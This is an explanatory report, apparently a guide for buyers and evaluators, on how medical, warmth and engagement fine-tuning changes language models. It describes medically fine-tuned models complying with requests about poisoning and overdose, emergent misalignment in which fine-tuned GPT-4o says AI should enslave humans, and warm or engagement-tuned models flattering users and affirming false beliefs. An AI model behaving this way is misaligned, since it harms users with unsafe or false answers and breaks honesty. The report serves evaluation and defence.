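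The parent models were not very cautious even before the medical training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 9 throughout, so the choice of general model made a bigger difference here than the medical training did. Scores also fell as conversations went on. The median across all models dropped from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, by which point both II-Medical models were below 4. A test that sends each request once, outside a conversation, would miss most of this drop.

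Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, used single questions on more serious subjects. Their benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 questions in ten categories, such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. The right response to each question is a refusal or a careful redirection. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, marked an answer as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even if that content was partial or hedged.

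Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions (about 18). Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical derivative, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% (about 673), and most of those answers contained concrete instructions. A second medical derivative of the same chat model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, about the same as a version that other developers had fine-tuned on general conversation (4.5%). So medical content alone doesn't explain UltraMedical's result. The cause must be something specific to its training, but Li and colleagues did not identify it.

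Li and colleagues also tested plain Llama-3.1-8B, the version from before Meta's instruction and safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 59.7% of the questions, close to UltraMedical's 61.2%. Either the medical training undid nearly all of Meta's safety training, or UltraMedical's developers started from the plain model, which had little safety training to lose. Li and colleagues list the chat model as the starting point, which supports the first explanation, but anyone who wants to rely on the jump from 1.6% to 61.2% should confirm the starting point with the developers.

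The benchmark also scored whether a reply gave safe and useful guidance in place of the harmful details. The general model got 96.2 out of 100 on this measure and UltraMedical got 48.1. A tool for doctors may reasonably refuse less, since a toxicologist has good reason to ask about lethal doses, but that doesn't justify UltraMedical's low score for guidance.

### Why UltraMedical gets opposite verdicts

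Nakao and Takemoto (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about UltraMedical in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They had 72 language models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and tested them with 270 harmful orders, in categories such as delaying an emergency response or exposing a patient's records. Fourteen of the models were medical, and the researchers compared each with its general counterpart.

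Seven of the fourteen medical models broke the rules less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models did better by 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its parent at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

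The two tests of UltraMedical differ in almost everything except the model:

| | MedHarm | Robot test |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical versions | Built on Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Built on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 |
| Input | A single question on a dangerous medical subject | A system prompt describing the robot, its 11 skills and the room, then one harmful order |
| Expected output | Ordinary text | Structured commands for the robot, or a refusal |
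| Judge | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4 |
| What counts as a failure | Any unsafe medical content | A breach of at least one of the American Medical Association's nine ethical principles |
| General model's failure rate | 1.6% | Over 60% for every Llama model |
| UltraMedical's failure rate | 61.2% | Lower than its counterparts', but still over 60% |

The last two rows explain most of the contradiction. Nakao and Takemoto report that all 17 models in their Llama family failed on more than 60% of the orders, and that family evidently includes the medical derivatives. UltraMedical therefore went along with most harmful requests in both tests. The general model it was compared with was almost perfect in MedHarm, so any change would look like harm, but it failed so often in the robot test that there was plenty of room to improve.

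The difference in format may explain why the same general model was so careful in MedHarm and so careless in the robot test. Meta trained it to refuse dangerous questions in conversation, but the robot test uses a structured command format, and Nakao and Takemoto point to earlier findings that refusals carry over poorly to structured output. The requests also differ in the knowledge they require. Ignoring an alarm takes no medical knowledge, whereas answering a question about a covert poison does, so a model with more medical knowledge can do more damage in MedHarm than in the robot test.

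The reason UltraMedical did slightly better than its counterparts at the robot task is less clear. Its training may have included material on medical ethics. Alternatively, training on medical questions may have made it worse at producing robot commands, so that it completed fewer orders, both harmful and harmless. The researchers tested harmless orders to catch models that refuse everything, but they counted explicit refusals, so they could have missed a model that got the commands wrong. Differences in versions are an unlikely explanation, since both studies included a version built on Llama 3.1.

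The studies also seem to disagree about Aloe, a family of medical models from Barcelona, because they compare it with different models. Li and colleagues call it the exception that improved safety, because Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B gave 23.9% unsafe answers against 59.7% for the plain Llama model it was built on. They credit the safety examples that Aloe's developers put into its training data. But a hospital would never use the plain model, and Meta's chat model gave only 1.6% unsafe answers. Nakao and Takemoto also found Aloe less safe than its general counterparts. Aloe's developers added caution to a model that had none, but less than Meta had added to its own version.

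The evidence shows that medical fine-tuning can make models much less safe, but not that it does so as a rule. The loss of safety depends on the training recipe, and a single type of test can miss it.

### Training on deliberately bad advice

In the cases so far, a model complied with harmful requests it should have declined. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley et al., Nature, 2026) describes a stranger effect, in which a fine-tuned model gives malicious answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

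Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. They then tested it on open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate reached 50% in some of the tests across different models. There was almost no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the answers therefore seems to matter more than the flaws.

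In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, or on reckless financial or sports advice. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. Even a small model, with half a billion weights, showed the effect.

The leading explanation comes from OpenAI. Pretraining text includes many kinds of speaker, from careful doctors to villains in novels, and a model has to represent them all to predict what each would write next. Training on harmful advice can reduce the loss by teaching the model each bad answer separately, or by strengthening its representation of the kind of speaker who gives bad advice. The second change would affect answers on every subject.

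Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, to compare the model before and after training on wrong advice about health and other subjects. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned model made them rarer. This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behaviour, although "persona" is the researchers' name for a pattern of numbers inside the model.

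All these experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they do not show that training on sound clinical data makes a model malicious. If anything, OpenAI's results suggest the opposite, because a few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. When OpenAI mixed good and bad advice, misalignment appeared only once around a quarter or more of the examples were wrong. A few errors among thousands of examples are therefore unlikely to cause it, but a medical company should still check its data for bad advice, particularly if the answers came from web forums or another model.

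### What repairs cost

The easiest repair is to add a line to the system prompt. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models that had broken the rules most often. The average failure rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, MedGemma 4B refused 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%, which made it useless as a robot's controller.

Filtering questions before they reach the model works much better, at least on questions like those in MedHarm. When Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier from Meta, checked the questions first, OpenBioLLM's rate of unsafe answers dropped from 61.8% to 0.1%. The filter also blocked some harmless questions. Li and colleagues report this as 7.4% of 1,000 medical exam questions in one part of their paper and 6.4% in another. The rate would probably be higher on some hospital wards, because the harmless questions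 they list as wrongly blocked include ones about sedation in intensive care and drugs for dying patients, which are routine there. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked almost no harmless questions but missed over half of the harmful ones.

When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a stock message. Placing the filter in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused well, lowered the score for safe and useful guidance from 96.2 to 1.3. The size of the drop means little, because the scoring treats a stock message as unhelpful by definition. But a person asking about an overdose may well need a better reply than a stock message.

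A company can also train the model again, this time on examples of safe answers. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers cut its average failure rate on four safety tests from 31.5% to 8.0%, but its average score on general tests of knowledge, science and mathematics fell from 43.8 to 38.0. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

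Wu and colleagues' own method avoids most of that loss. They give one copy of the model a written safety policy in its prompt, let a second copy answer without the policy, and train the second copy to match the first copy's word probabilities. Failures fell to 7.0%, and the general ability score was 44.6, slightly higher than before training. Unnecessary refusals still rose, but about half as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. However, they started from general models, so how the method would affect the medical skill of an already specialised model is an open question.

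Adding more safety data does not always help. Paramkusham mixed answers from a well-known preference collection into the training data to keep the models cautious, but their failures to refuse rose by another 9.6 points on average. People had chosen each of those answers over one alternative, and many are ordinary helpful replies, so they may have trained the models further to comply.

Chhabra and colleagues repair the weights directly, without training. They take the refusal direction r from the parent and edit some of the medical model's weights so that a layer's output h becomes

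h′ = h + βr

β is large when h resembles the layer's outputs for harmful prompts and close to zero otherwise, so the edit pushes the model towards refusing mainly when the request is harmful. On a set of harmful medical requests, compliance fell from 28.8% to 11.6% for the medical version of Llama 2 and from 20.0% to 5.4% for a medical version of Gemma 2.

Neither model lost accuracy on two standard collections of medical questions. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, whereas an older way of pushing models towards refusal made both refuse nearly everything. This repair seems to offer the best trade-off so far, but the harmless requests were general ones, so nobody has checked whether the repaired models still answer a doctor's question about treating an overdose. The models are also old and small by current standards, and the method requires the weights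 of both the product and the model it was fine-tuned from.

Another approach steers the model while it answers, without changing its weights. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) uses a second, well-behaved general model to work out the direction in which to push the specialised one. Older methods mix in the second model's word probabilities, which can stop a specialised model from ending its answer on time. In one mathematics model, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%, largely because extra text buried correct answers. The newer method avoids this failure because it does not mix word probabilities, but it requires running a second model alongside the first.

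Gan and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma 1.5, Google's medical model, and found that it was still well aligned, so there was little to repair. This is an encouraging sign about Google's training, although earlier MedGemma models did poorly in JMedEthicBench's longer conversations.

### Run the same safety test on the product and its parent

Nobody can predict from the words "medically fine-tuned" how much safety behaviour a model has lost, so a buyer should ask the vendor to measure it. The vendor should give the same harmful requests, in the same format, to the product and to the exact general model it came from. If the vendor built the product on a plain model without safety training, as Aloe's developers did, the comparison should also include the general chat version, because the buyer could use that instead.

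The vendor should test a chat product with conversations of several turns as well as single questions, and a product that fills in forms or issues commands in those formats. These tests should cover the finished product, with its system prompt and filters, and also the model without them. A filter can hide the loss of nearly all the model's safety behaviour, and the buyer would discover this only when the filter missed something or an update removed the filter.

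The test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about the highest safe dose of a sedative. Without them, a product could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Evaluators should report results separately for each kind of harm. In MedHarm, xAI's general model Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of the questions overall, but to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons. A perfect score on a short test is also limited evidence of safety, because a product that handles all of 100 harmful requests safely could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%.

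Finally, somebody should read a sample of the replies. Paramkusham at first seemed to find that fine-tuning had destroyed one model's safety behaviour. But the scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model's refusals used a curly one, so it missed them.

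## Why training for a warm style can lower accuracy

In the cases so far, developers fine-tuned a model to change its knowledge or behaviour. The maker of a companion or therapy chatbot may only want it to sound kinder, but training for a kinder tone can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a paper published in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five general models to write more warmly, and all five then made more mistakes.

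The warm models also showed more sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The researchers defined it more narrowly as affirming what the user believes, whether or not it is true, which they could measure with factual questions.

### Rewriting the answers and testing the models

The researchers took conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection and sorted them into six kinds, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. They drew equally from each kind, partly so that training would not teach the models to stop refusing. The sample contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in the voice of a close, supportive friend, adding empathy, reassurance and informal phrasing without changing any facts.

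They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: two versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion weights), Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. For all but GPT-4o they used LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only small added matrices. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a score based on GPT-2, a small early language model. The score is high if GPT-2 assigns a text a higher probability after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

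The test questions came from four collections. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and a disinformation set of 125 questions covers conspiracy theories and similar claims. The fourth, MedQA, contains US medical exam questions. The researchers reworded these, changing "a 15-year-old boy" to "my brother, a 15-year-old", for example. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

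The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the collection. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation set and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points, after adjusting for differences between models and collections.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and admiration for the chatbot narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

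Some of the mistakes don't seem to come from missing knowledge. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives examples. In one, the warm GPT-4o was asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part. It named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

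### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The Nature paper's abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, which seems inconsistent with an average of 7.43. A table in the earlier version shows where the larger numbers come from by listing results for each model and type of message. The figures below are the percentage points of accuracy each model lost after warmth training, averaged over the four collections. The last column is the simple average of the five models, so it differs slightly from the adjusted figures above.

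| User's message | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral Small | Qwen 32B | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.2 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| With a false belief | 5.2 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| With sadness | 13.0 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| With both | 15.1 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 27.5 | 6.9 | 14.7 |

Accuracy losses of 10 points or more are common when the user is sad, and Qwen loses nearly 30 points when the user is both sad and mistaken. GPT-4o's largest loss for any type of message is 8.1 points. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse conditions for four of the models rather than the typical effect.

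Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), confuses percentage points with relative increases when it gives the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". On plain questions, GPT-4o's error rate rose from about 8% to about 12%, an increase of about four percentage points, or about 50% more mistakes.

The table also shows that when the user was sad, the gap widened for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed for Mistral Small and GPT-4o. So the loss of accuracy is fairly general, but the extra loss with a sad user depends on the model.

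### How much of it is sycophancy?

A model that gives a wrong answer to a mistaken user may have agreed with the user, or it may not have known the answer in the first place. To separate the two, the researchers asked each question with and without the false belief and compared the error rates:

sycophancy = error rate with the false belief − error rate without it

Comparing a model's error rates with and without a false belief in the prompt cancels out the questions it gets wrong either way. In the earlier version's table, a false belief raised the original GPT-4o's error rate by 2.4 points and the warm GPT-4o's by 5.1, so warmth training roughly doubled its sycophancy on this measure. The warm Mistral Small was much less accurate than the original but no more sycophantic. A false belief raised its error rate by 5.6 points, compared with 7.4 for the original.

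Across all models and message types, the warm models' error rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user's message contained no false belief, and 11.0 points higher when it did. Only the 3.4-point difference is extra sycophancy. The paper's other headline figure, that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, seems to come from dividing the full 11 points by the original models' error rate of about a quarter. That figure fairly describes what a mistaken user would experience, but it overstates how much the tendency to agree grew.

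### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so the researchers first checked for a general loss of ability. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the lower accuracy of the other four models.

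The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so they had not lost their caution in the way the previous section described. Refusals of ordinary questions may have affected the comparison, however, because the researchers left them out of the medical scores. The original Llama 70B declined 633 of roughly 14,000 medical messages and the warm version only 50, so the warm version attempted hundreds of questions on which the original had no score. This could explain a few points of the MedQA gap for the two Llama models, but the other three models declined very few questions.

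The warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers have less room for the right fact. But adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

As the most important control, the researchers had the same answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional) and fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were always lower than the warm models'. So neither the conversations nor fine-tuning in general can explain the warm models' higher error rates.

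This control also suggests that errors introduced in the rewriting did not cause the drop in accuracy. The researchers compared only 50 of the warm answers with the originals, so they could have missed errors that GPT-4o introduced. But they made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, which should have carried over most such errors, and the cold models did not get worse.

The cold-trained control has weaknesses. Cold answers are also more direct than warm ones, which may itself improve accuracy. And the cold GPT-4o was trained at a lower setting than the warm one, because its training was unstable at the higher setting.

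Finally, the researchers put the warm instructions in the system prompt instead of training the models on them. The drops in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. In the paper's earlier version, Qwen lost 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the question included a false belief. Llama 70B gained 4 points on plain questions but lost almost 4 when the user was both sad and mistaken. A company that creates a friendly persona with a prompt alone therefore faces the same risk, though a smaller one.

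### Why a standard test can miss the damage

Standard tests use plain questions, often with multiple-choice answers, but users of a companion tend to mention how they feel and what they already believe. The messages below are invented, but follow the pattern of the experiment.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Plain | Can coughing hard stop a heart attack? |
| With sadness | I've had an awful month and I feel so low. Can coughing hard stop a heart attack? |
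| With a false belief | Can coughing hard stop a heart attack? I told my friends that it can. |

The right answer to all three is no, and a good reply would add that anyone who may be having a heart attack should call an ambulance. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, published a summary under the same title as the Nature paper. In the summary, a warm model's answer to a question like this one includes the phrase "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

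The warm Llama 8B lost a quarter of a point on plain questions, but 13 points when sadness was added to the same questions. A tester who used only the plain questions would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

### Why would kindness cost accuracy?

One explanation is that the models learned from people to associate warmth with agreement. Friends soften bad news, tell white lies and let small errors pass, so warm language often appears alongside agreement in human writing. A model trained to write more warmly may therefore also agree more, even if no training example contains a false statement. This fits the evidence from the previous section that training on one narrow trait can strengthen others that appear with it in the pretraining text.

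The other explanation is that preference training created the link. If raters tended to prefer a pleasant answer to a correct but unwelcome one, the models had already learned to favour pleasantness over accuracy when the two conflict, and warmth training strengthened that tendency.

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed both explanations but tested neither. Their results can't distinguish between the two because all five models had instruction training before the experiment. Repeating it on models without preference training would help. If those models also lost accuracy, raters could not be the whole cause.

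It is also unclear how far the findings apply to products on sale now, because the five models date from 2024. GPT-4o, the strongest of them, lost less accuracy in its worst condition than the others did in theirs. This may mean that better models are less affected, but one model is weak evidence. (OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for being too sycophantic, which the next section discusses.) A large company may also train its models more carefully than with a single round of fine-tuning on rewritten answers, although many small makers of companions probably do something very similar.

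The test messages were also artificial. People rarely announce their despair and then ask a trivia question, so the averages may overstate how often the problem arises. On the other hand, the training conversations were ordinary ChatGPT chats, and companion makers may train on far more intimate ones. The researchers also found early signs that warm models were too ready to affirm users who asked for personal advice. That error is harder to detect because personal advice has no answer key.

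### The case against blaming warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused much of the drop in accuracy. They rebuilt the training set from the same public collection, making it almost ten times as large, with 15,870 conversations. They then fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion weights, training one version of each on warm answers and another on the original answers with their tone unchanged.

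Models trained on the unchanged answers often did as badly as those trained on the warm ones, or worse. Llama 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 9 points with either kind of answer. A DeepSeek model lost 14 points on TriviaQA after training on the unchanged answers and only 5 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss came from training on long, chatty conversations that had little in common with the test questions.

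This seems to conflict with the Nature experiment, in which training on cold answers did no harm. Shi and colleagues do not discuss that control in their main text. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o had rewritten the cold answers, whereas the unchanged ones came straight from an early version of ChatGPT and may have been worse than what the newer models would have written. The larger training set could also have done more harm.

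The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues tested the models trained on warm and unchanged answers with plain questions, but not with sad or mistaken users. In the Nature experiment, the warm Llama 8B lost almost no accuracy on plain questions, and most of the damage appeared with sad or mistaken users. Shi and colleagues also measured sycophancy differently, by stating a user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research and checking whether the model chose the same option. Such questions often have no correct option. The untrained models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time, so warmth had little room to increase agreement.

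A second experiment in the same paper gives some support to the Nature result. Shi and colleagues trained the three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with every answer written warmly. Accuracy on plain factual questions barely changed. But on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 percentage points. The test has only 125 questions, so the size of each drop is approximate.

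Shi and colleagues have shown that fine-tuning on poorly matched conversations can harm a model in ways unrelated to tone. Their work does not establish that warmth is harmless when a user is upset or wrong, and the Nature experiment is still the better evidence on that question.

### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Attempts to combine warmth with accuracy have partly succeeded. Shi and colleagues trained the same three models on the same 4,803 questions, but matched the tone of the answers to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for mistaken users, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. On the honesty test, all three models scored 7 to 29 points higher than after uniformly warm training, but they still sided with the user's opinion more than 90% of the time. On MedQA they scored 2 to 4 points lower than before training, while the uniformly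 warm versions stayed within 2 points of their starting scores.

One system prompt instructed the model to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate, but never to let warmth lead it to agree with a false claim. With this prompt, Llama 8B's honesty score was 85%, compared with 50% for a prompt that asked only for concise, accurate answers. Its empathy score also rose, from 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5. The warm prompt from the Nature experiment raised empathy further, to 4.7, but its honesty score was only 38%, and it lowered the score on medical exam questions from 55% to 43%. The company could therefore keep a little of the added warmth without lowering honesty or medical accuracy, though the model still took the user's side on 77% of the opinion questions.

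The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored each reply mainly for empathy. Empathy rose from 3.6 to 3.9, while factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The reward included a score for accuracy, but the scoring model had no reference answers to check against. This was one run on one small model, so it is weak evidence of what a better reward could do.

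Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Both ideas are sensible, but neither paper tested them.

### A test a buyer can copy

The buyer needs about 100 questions from the product's field, each with a known right answer and a plausible wrong one. The buyer should ask the product each question in four versions: plain, with a sentence expressing sadness, with the wrong answer stated as the user's belief, and with both additions. The sad sentence should vary from question to question, but for any given question it should stay the same across every system tested.

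It is worth testing the sad sentence both before and after the question, because Shi and colleagues found that its position could matter. They also found that emotion can cause a different kind of failure. When they added emotional sentences to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

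The same messages should then go to the parent model. If the vendor won't name it, the buyer can ask for the product with its warm persona switched off, although that only removes the effect of the prompt. The extra sycophancy that comes with the product is

(product's errors with the belief − product's errors without it) − (parent's errors with the belief − parent's errors without it)

The test should also include a few questions in which the user's belief is correct, because otherwise a product could score well by contradicting everyone.

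The marking should be stricter than in the Nature experiment. Under the instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues published with the earlier version, an answer was correct if any part of it matched the right answer, and wrong only if it supported the wrong answer or contradicted the right one. A reply that some people believe in the moon landings and others have doubts could therefore avoid being marked wrong. A buyer should count evasive replies separately, because they are little help to someone asking whether to call an ambulance.

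A hundred questions are enough to reveal a large problem but not a small one. If the product alone gets 16 questions wrong and the parent alone gets 6 wrong, the gap is 10 percentage points. By the same coin-toss check as for medical models, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Establishing a 5-point gap with the same confidence would take more than 300 questions.

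The plain version gives the buyer a baseline even without a parent model to compare. If the product answers 90 questions correctly when they are asked plainly but only 75 when the user sounds sad, it is less reliable for upset users, whatever caused the drop.

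## What changes when a companion is trained for engagement

Some companion makers train their models for engagement, rewarding them based on how often and how much people use the product. The warm models in the previous section learned their tone from rewritten example answers, with no reward for keeping users talking.

### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at the company described an early method for raising engagement. They started with a version of GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion weights) fine-tuned on novels. They automatically labelled millions of its logged replies by whether the user kept writing afterwards and whether the user pressed the button for a different reply.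 They then trained a small reward model to predict those labels.

For each message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score from the reward model. This left the chatbot's weights unchanged but lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% in live tests.

The company cared more about whether people came back. Chai Research describes its "north star metric" as the percentage of new users who send at least one message on day 30. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models on this measure, each against the same chatbot without one:

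| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many extra users as prolonging conversations did. So a companion can improve retention without making conversations much longer. Engagement also depends on factors other than what a reply says. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

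### One training cycle at Meta

Meta has published a much fuller account, and its method does change the model's weights. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The parent model is Llama 3.1 70B. Meta developed the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by spring 2025. The researchers state that their goal was to improve engagement.

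Each cycle starts with logged conversations from the version in use. Software removes those that fail privacy or safety checks and thins out near-duplicates. The researchers then balance the sample so that at least 10% is opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no character supplies more than 3%.

Trained annotators read a character's description and part of a conversation, then choose the more engaging of two replies. Some chat with the character themselves and judge it after every turn. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. The researchers discard pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour replies just for being long or having more emojis.

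From these choices they train the reward model, which gives a reply y in a conversation x a score r(x, y). For each pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

This is the standard preference formula from the first section, with "more engaging" in place of "better". The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point above the rejected one and about 1.31 if it scores one point below, so training changes the weights more in the second case.

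The researchers next generate several replies to real users' messages and keep the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. They fine-tune the model on these replies, along with safety examples and some of Llama's general training data, and use a further set of preferred and rejected replies to make small safety and style fixes. They then apply reinforcement learning using the reward model's scores. This stage covers only the next reply, so it doesn't directly reward a long conversation.

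Finally, Meta runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the current one, typically 10% of traffic each, and compares their behaviour over seven days.

The annotators' preferences therefore mostly shape the weights, while users' behaviour determines which versions and methods Meta keeps. For example, Meta switched to a different reinforcement learning method because it did better in an A/B test. Users' behaviour also has a smaller influence on training, because predictions of whether a user will write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up help to select the fine-tuning examples.

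Meta decided not to use predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict these ratings learns to score flattery highly. It also scores long answers above clarifying questions.

### Breadth, depth and lift

Meta measures engagement in two ways. Breadth is about how regularly people use the characters:

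breadth = the average, over all users in the group, of (days with any engagement ÷ days in the test)

Depth is about how much they use them, and it leaves out anyone who did not use them at all:

depth = total engagement in the group ÷ number of users with any engagement

The paper does not define "engagement" here precisely, but its appendix gives a user's total messages sent as an example. For both measures, the result of a test is the percentage lift:

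lift = 100 × (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1)

As an invented example, suppose people in the control group use the characters on 2.0 days out of seven on average, and people in the test group on 2.1. Breadth rises from 0.286 to 0.300, a lift of 5%. If the control group's 600 active users send 24,000 messages, they average 40 each. An average of 46 in the test group would be a depth lift of 15%.

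Depth can rise without anyone writing more if light users leave. If 200 of those 600 users normally send only ten messages each, and a new model drives them away, the remaining 400 still send 22,000 messages. The average rises 37.5%, from 40 to 55. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two numbers need to be read together.

### How much engagement rose

Version 14 had the largest breadth lift, at 8.8%, and version 13 had the largest depth lift, at 19.4%. Lifts of that size would take someone who used the characters two days a week and sent 40 messages to 2.18 days and about 48 messages. Meta published no absolute averages, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the lifts represent.

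The table also gives the reward model's win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same message. Meta calculated this separately for messages from real users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, users' messages | Win rate, internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
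| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight released versions improved both measures, but their figures show that only six did, because version 8 lost a little breadth. The 95% intervals for both lifts exclude zero in only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14). These are still strong results, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for a difference between the groups.

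Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and the researchers credit that feature with the version's entire gain, a 1.7% lift in breadth. In version 10, the characters began sending pictures unasked, which the researchers call the main driver of engagement. Version 13 was probably measured against the failed version 12, in which case its depth gain over version 11 was about 16%.

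### What else changed

The characters lectured people less and became more cheerful. Nie and colleagues report that preachy answers fell from about 25% to under 18%, and that answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Another language model classified the answers.

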